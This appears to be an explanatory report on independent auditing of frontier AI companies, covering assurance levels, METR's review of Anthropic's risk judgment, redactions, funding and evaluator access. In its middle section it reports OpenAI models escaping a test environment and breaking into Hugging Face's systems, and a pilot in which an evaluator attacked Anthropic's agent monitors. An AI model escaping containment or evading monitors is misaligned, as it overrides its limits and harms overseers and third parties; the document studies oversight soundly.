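An outside auditor's conclusion is worth more if the auditor saw more and took less on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels on this basis.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
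| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews; at least months | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Full access to all models, and the right to examine any decision or process; several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size |
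| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections; continuous | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it would probably miss those that only skilled prompting reveals, and it cannot detect deliberate concealment. At level 2, auditors can also catch a company that reports only its favourable results. A level 3 audit should expose most concealment, but someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would still want level 4 when the stakes are very high.

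In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be reached by mid-2026 with some investment. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Large investments might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, they thought, but they called both dates uncertain. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

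They also estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Even at the lowest figure, auditing the developers of all three models would cost the invented hospital group $900,000, so it will have to rely on audits that someone else pays for.

Assessments do not always fit one level. Charnock and colleagues describe a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and had so much material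 that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both teams worked inside the company, which gave them deeper access than a level 1 audit usually involves. But they worked for no longer than a short level 1 audit and on a much narrower subject. A single level for the whole assessment would hide these differences, so an auditor should state the level for each conclusion.

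### METR's review of the automated research section

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's review of the section containing this judgment, published in May, is a detailed example of an outsider checking a developer's reasoning.

Anthropic gave METR a private supplement to the report. It contained an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, the questions from a staff survey, and details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. METR also used material from its earlier review of a sabotage report, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

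The survey, which had 16 respondents, was the main evidence because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a million, so the answers could not show that the chance was very low.

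METR also doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately, since its own experiments had shown that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them. Its minor concerns were the small sample and the wording, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", which METR treated as a significant error in its original review. METR also noted that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could push the results towards low risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it read.

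The argument had gaps that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could accelerate massively even without full automation, for example if AI did all engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences, which METR thought was probably right but wanted Anthropic to justify.

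Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months in public use, during which there was no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report's evidence. The public use came after the release, so it supports the rating in hindsight but could not have justified the original decision.

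METR wrote two reviews of the report, one of the late April version and one of the version it expected Anthropic to publish. It expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had not directly answered the question, and to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. Because of these expected corrections, METR removed one significant and one minor criticism from the second review. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design and of the main argument, and the rating did not change.

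For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as more efficient algorithms. These changes could improve later decisions, but the review came too late to delay the release of Opus 4.6.

### How companies respond to outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. It collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, which it then narrowed down.

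| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no adequate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

Only 25 of the 179 findings received an adequate response from the company. An adequate response had to be specific and proportionate to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

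The share of findings that led to a fix could be much higher than 14%, but outsiders cannot tell how much higher. If a developer fixed a fault quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, the finding would fall in the 86% counted as having no response. Auditors also often let a company correct problems before they publish, as Brundage and colleagues note, and some of those problems may never appear as adverse findings. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the newest reports.

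The study is stronger evidence about accountability. If a company doesn't link its fixes to findings, the next evaluator won't know what to retest, and a buyer can't tell whether a published fault still exists. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for access, response and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. One of the four researchers, Stephen Casper, also contributed to the Brundage and Charnock papers, which both call for more outside scrutiny.

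### Who pays, and who controls access

About 166 of the 519 evaluations in system cards were done by outside evaluators. According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the same organisations work with multiple developers, and some receive money from companies they help evaluate. A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government funders support much of this work. The findings cover only funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

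An evaluator with other sources of income risks less by offending a developer. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and success. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would still satisfy the second condition. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3 and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

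The dispute is also about staffing, authority and personal ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who are related to, romantically involved with or living with its staff, but it does not mention friendships.

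METR criticized the February report, which is some evidence that these ties do not silence METR. The point about authority is harder to answer, because even an honest evaluator has to leave if the company withdraws its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Someone who distrusts the movement might suspect these evaluators of exaggerating risks, while Gyges suspects them of being too lenient. Evaluators can best answer both suspicions by publishing enough evidence for others to check.

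Developers also choose who tests their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September. If a developer can refuse one evaluator and accept another, the list of evaluators in a system card does not show whether the developer refused a more thorough one. An auditor should ask which organisations the developer turned down, and why.

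### Who controls publication

METR had to let Anthropic check its May review before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review, but it did neither. METR said it wanted to limit this power to redactions in future.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

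A developer without a veto can still withhold much of the evidence. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

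*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a public version can omit. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

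The number matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and crossing that threshold can make outside review compulsory. A research speed-up of two would not be enough to cross it, since overall AI progress must also be twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Still, "less than two" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and a board or regulator would probably prepare differently for each.

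### What staff may tell evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In a hypothetical case, a developer fires a safety researcher after the researcher talks to an outside evaluator. The developer says the researcher mishandled confidential information, while the researcher says briefing the evaluator was part of the job.

An outsider might not be able to tell which of them is right. A company can have good reason to discipline someone who mishandles secrets, even in a conversation with an approved evaluator. But other employees may become more guarded with evaluators whichever account is right. Before an assessment starts, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing on what staff may discuss, which channels they may use, and who decides unclear cases. An auditor who interviews staff should report whether a manager was present.

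### How much should stay confidential

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full description of a weakness in a bioweapons filter, for instance, would help attackers more than it would help most readers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

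Giving evaluators secrets also makes them targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used many of its credits. In May, other intruders probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators with employee-like access to several developers would be even more attractive targets.

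The case against leaving the judgement to developers is that they have a stake in the answer and can overlook their own mistakes. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. METR's three-week pilot is direct evidence from AI, because one outsider found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company's own staff had missed.

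In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions whether private auditing is enough. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra values outside evaluators, but thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. This is a strong objection to redacting the evidence behind a disputed method. It is a weaker objection to redacting details such as a filter's exact weaknesses, because other researchers seldom need them to assess the reasoning.

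Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether each redaction affected a conclusion. The developer would then publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts and report its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body, such as Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and then to government if that failed. Under this system, researchers conducting a study like the Belfer Center's could trace a finding from discovery to repair.

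Buyers and the public need different information from an audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the assessed company and an oversight body receive the full findings, while the public gets a statement of the scope, result and limitations. A business that uses another company's model would receive the findings relevant to its own system, without the developer's trade secrets. The invented hospital group could then learn how Model A performs with the group's own instructions and patients, even if the developer never published the full audit.
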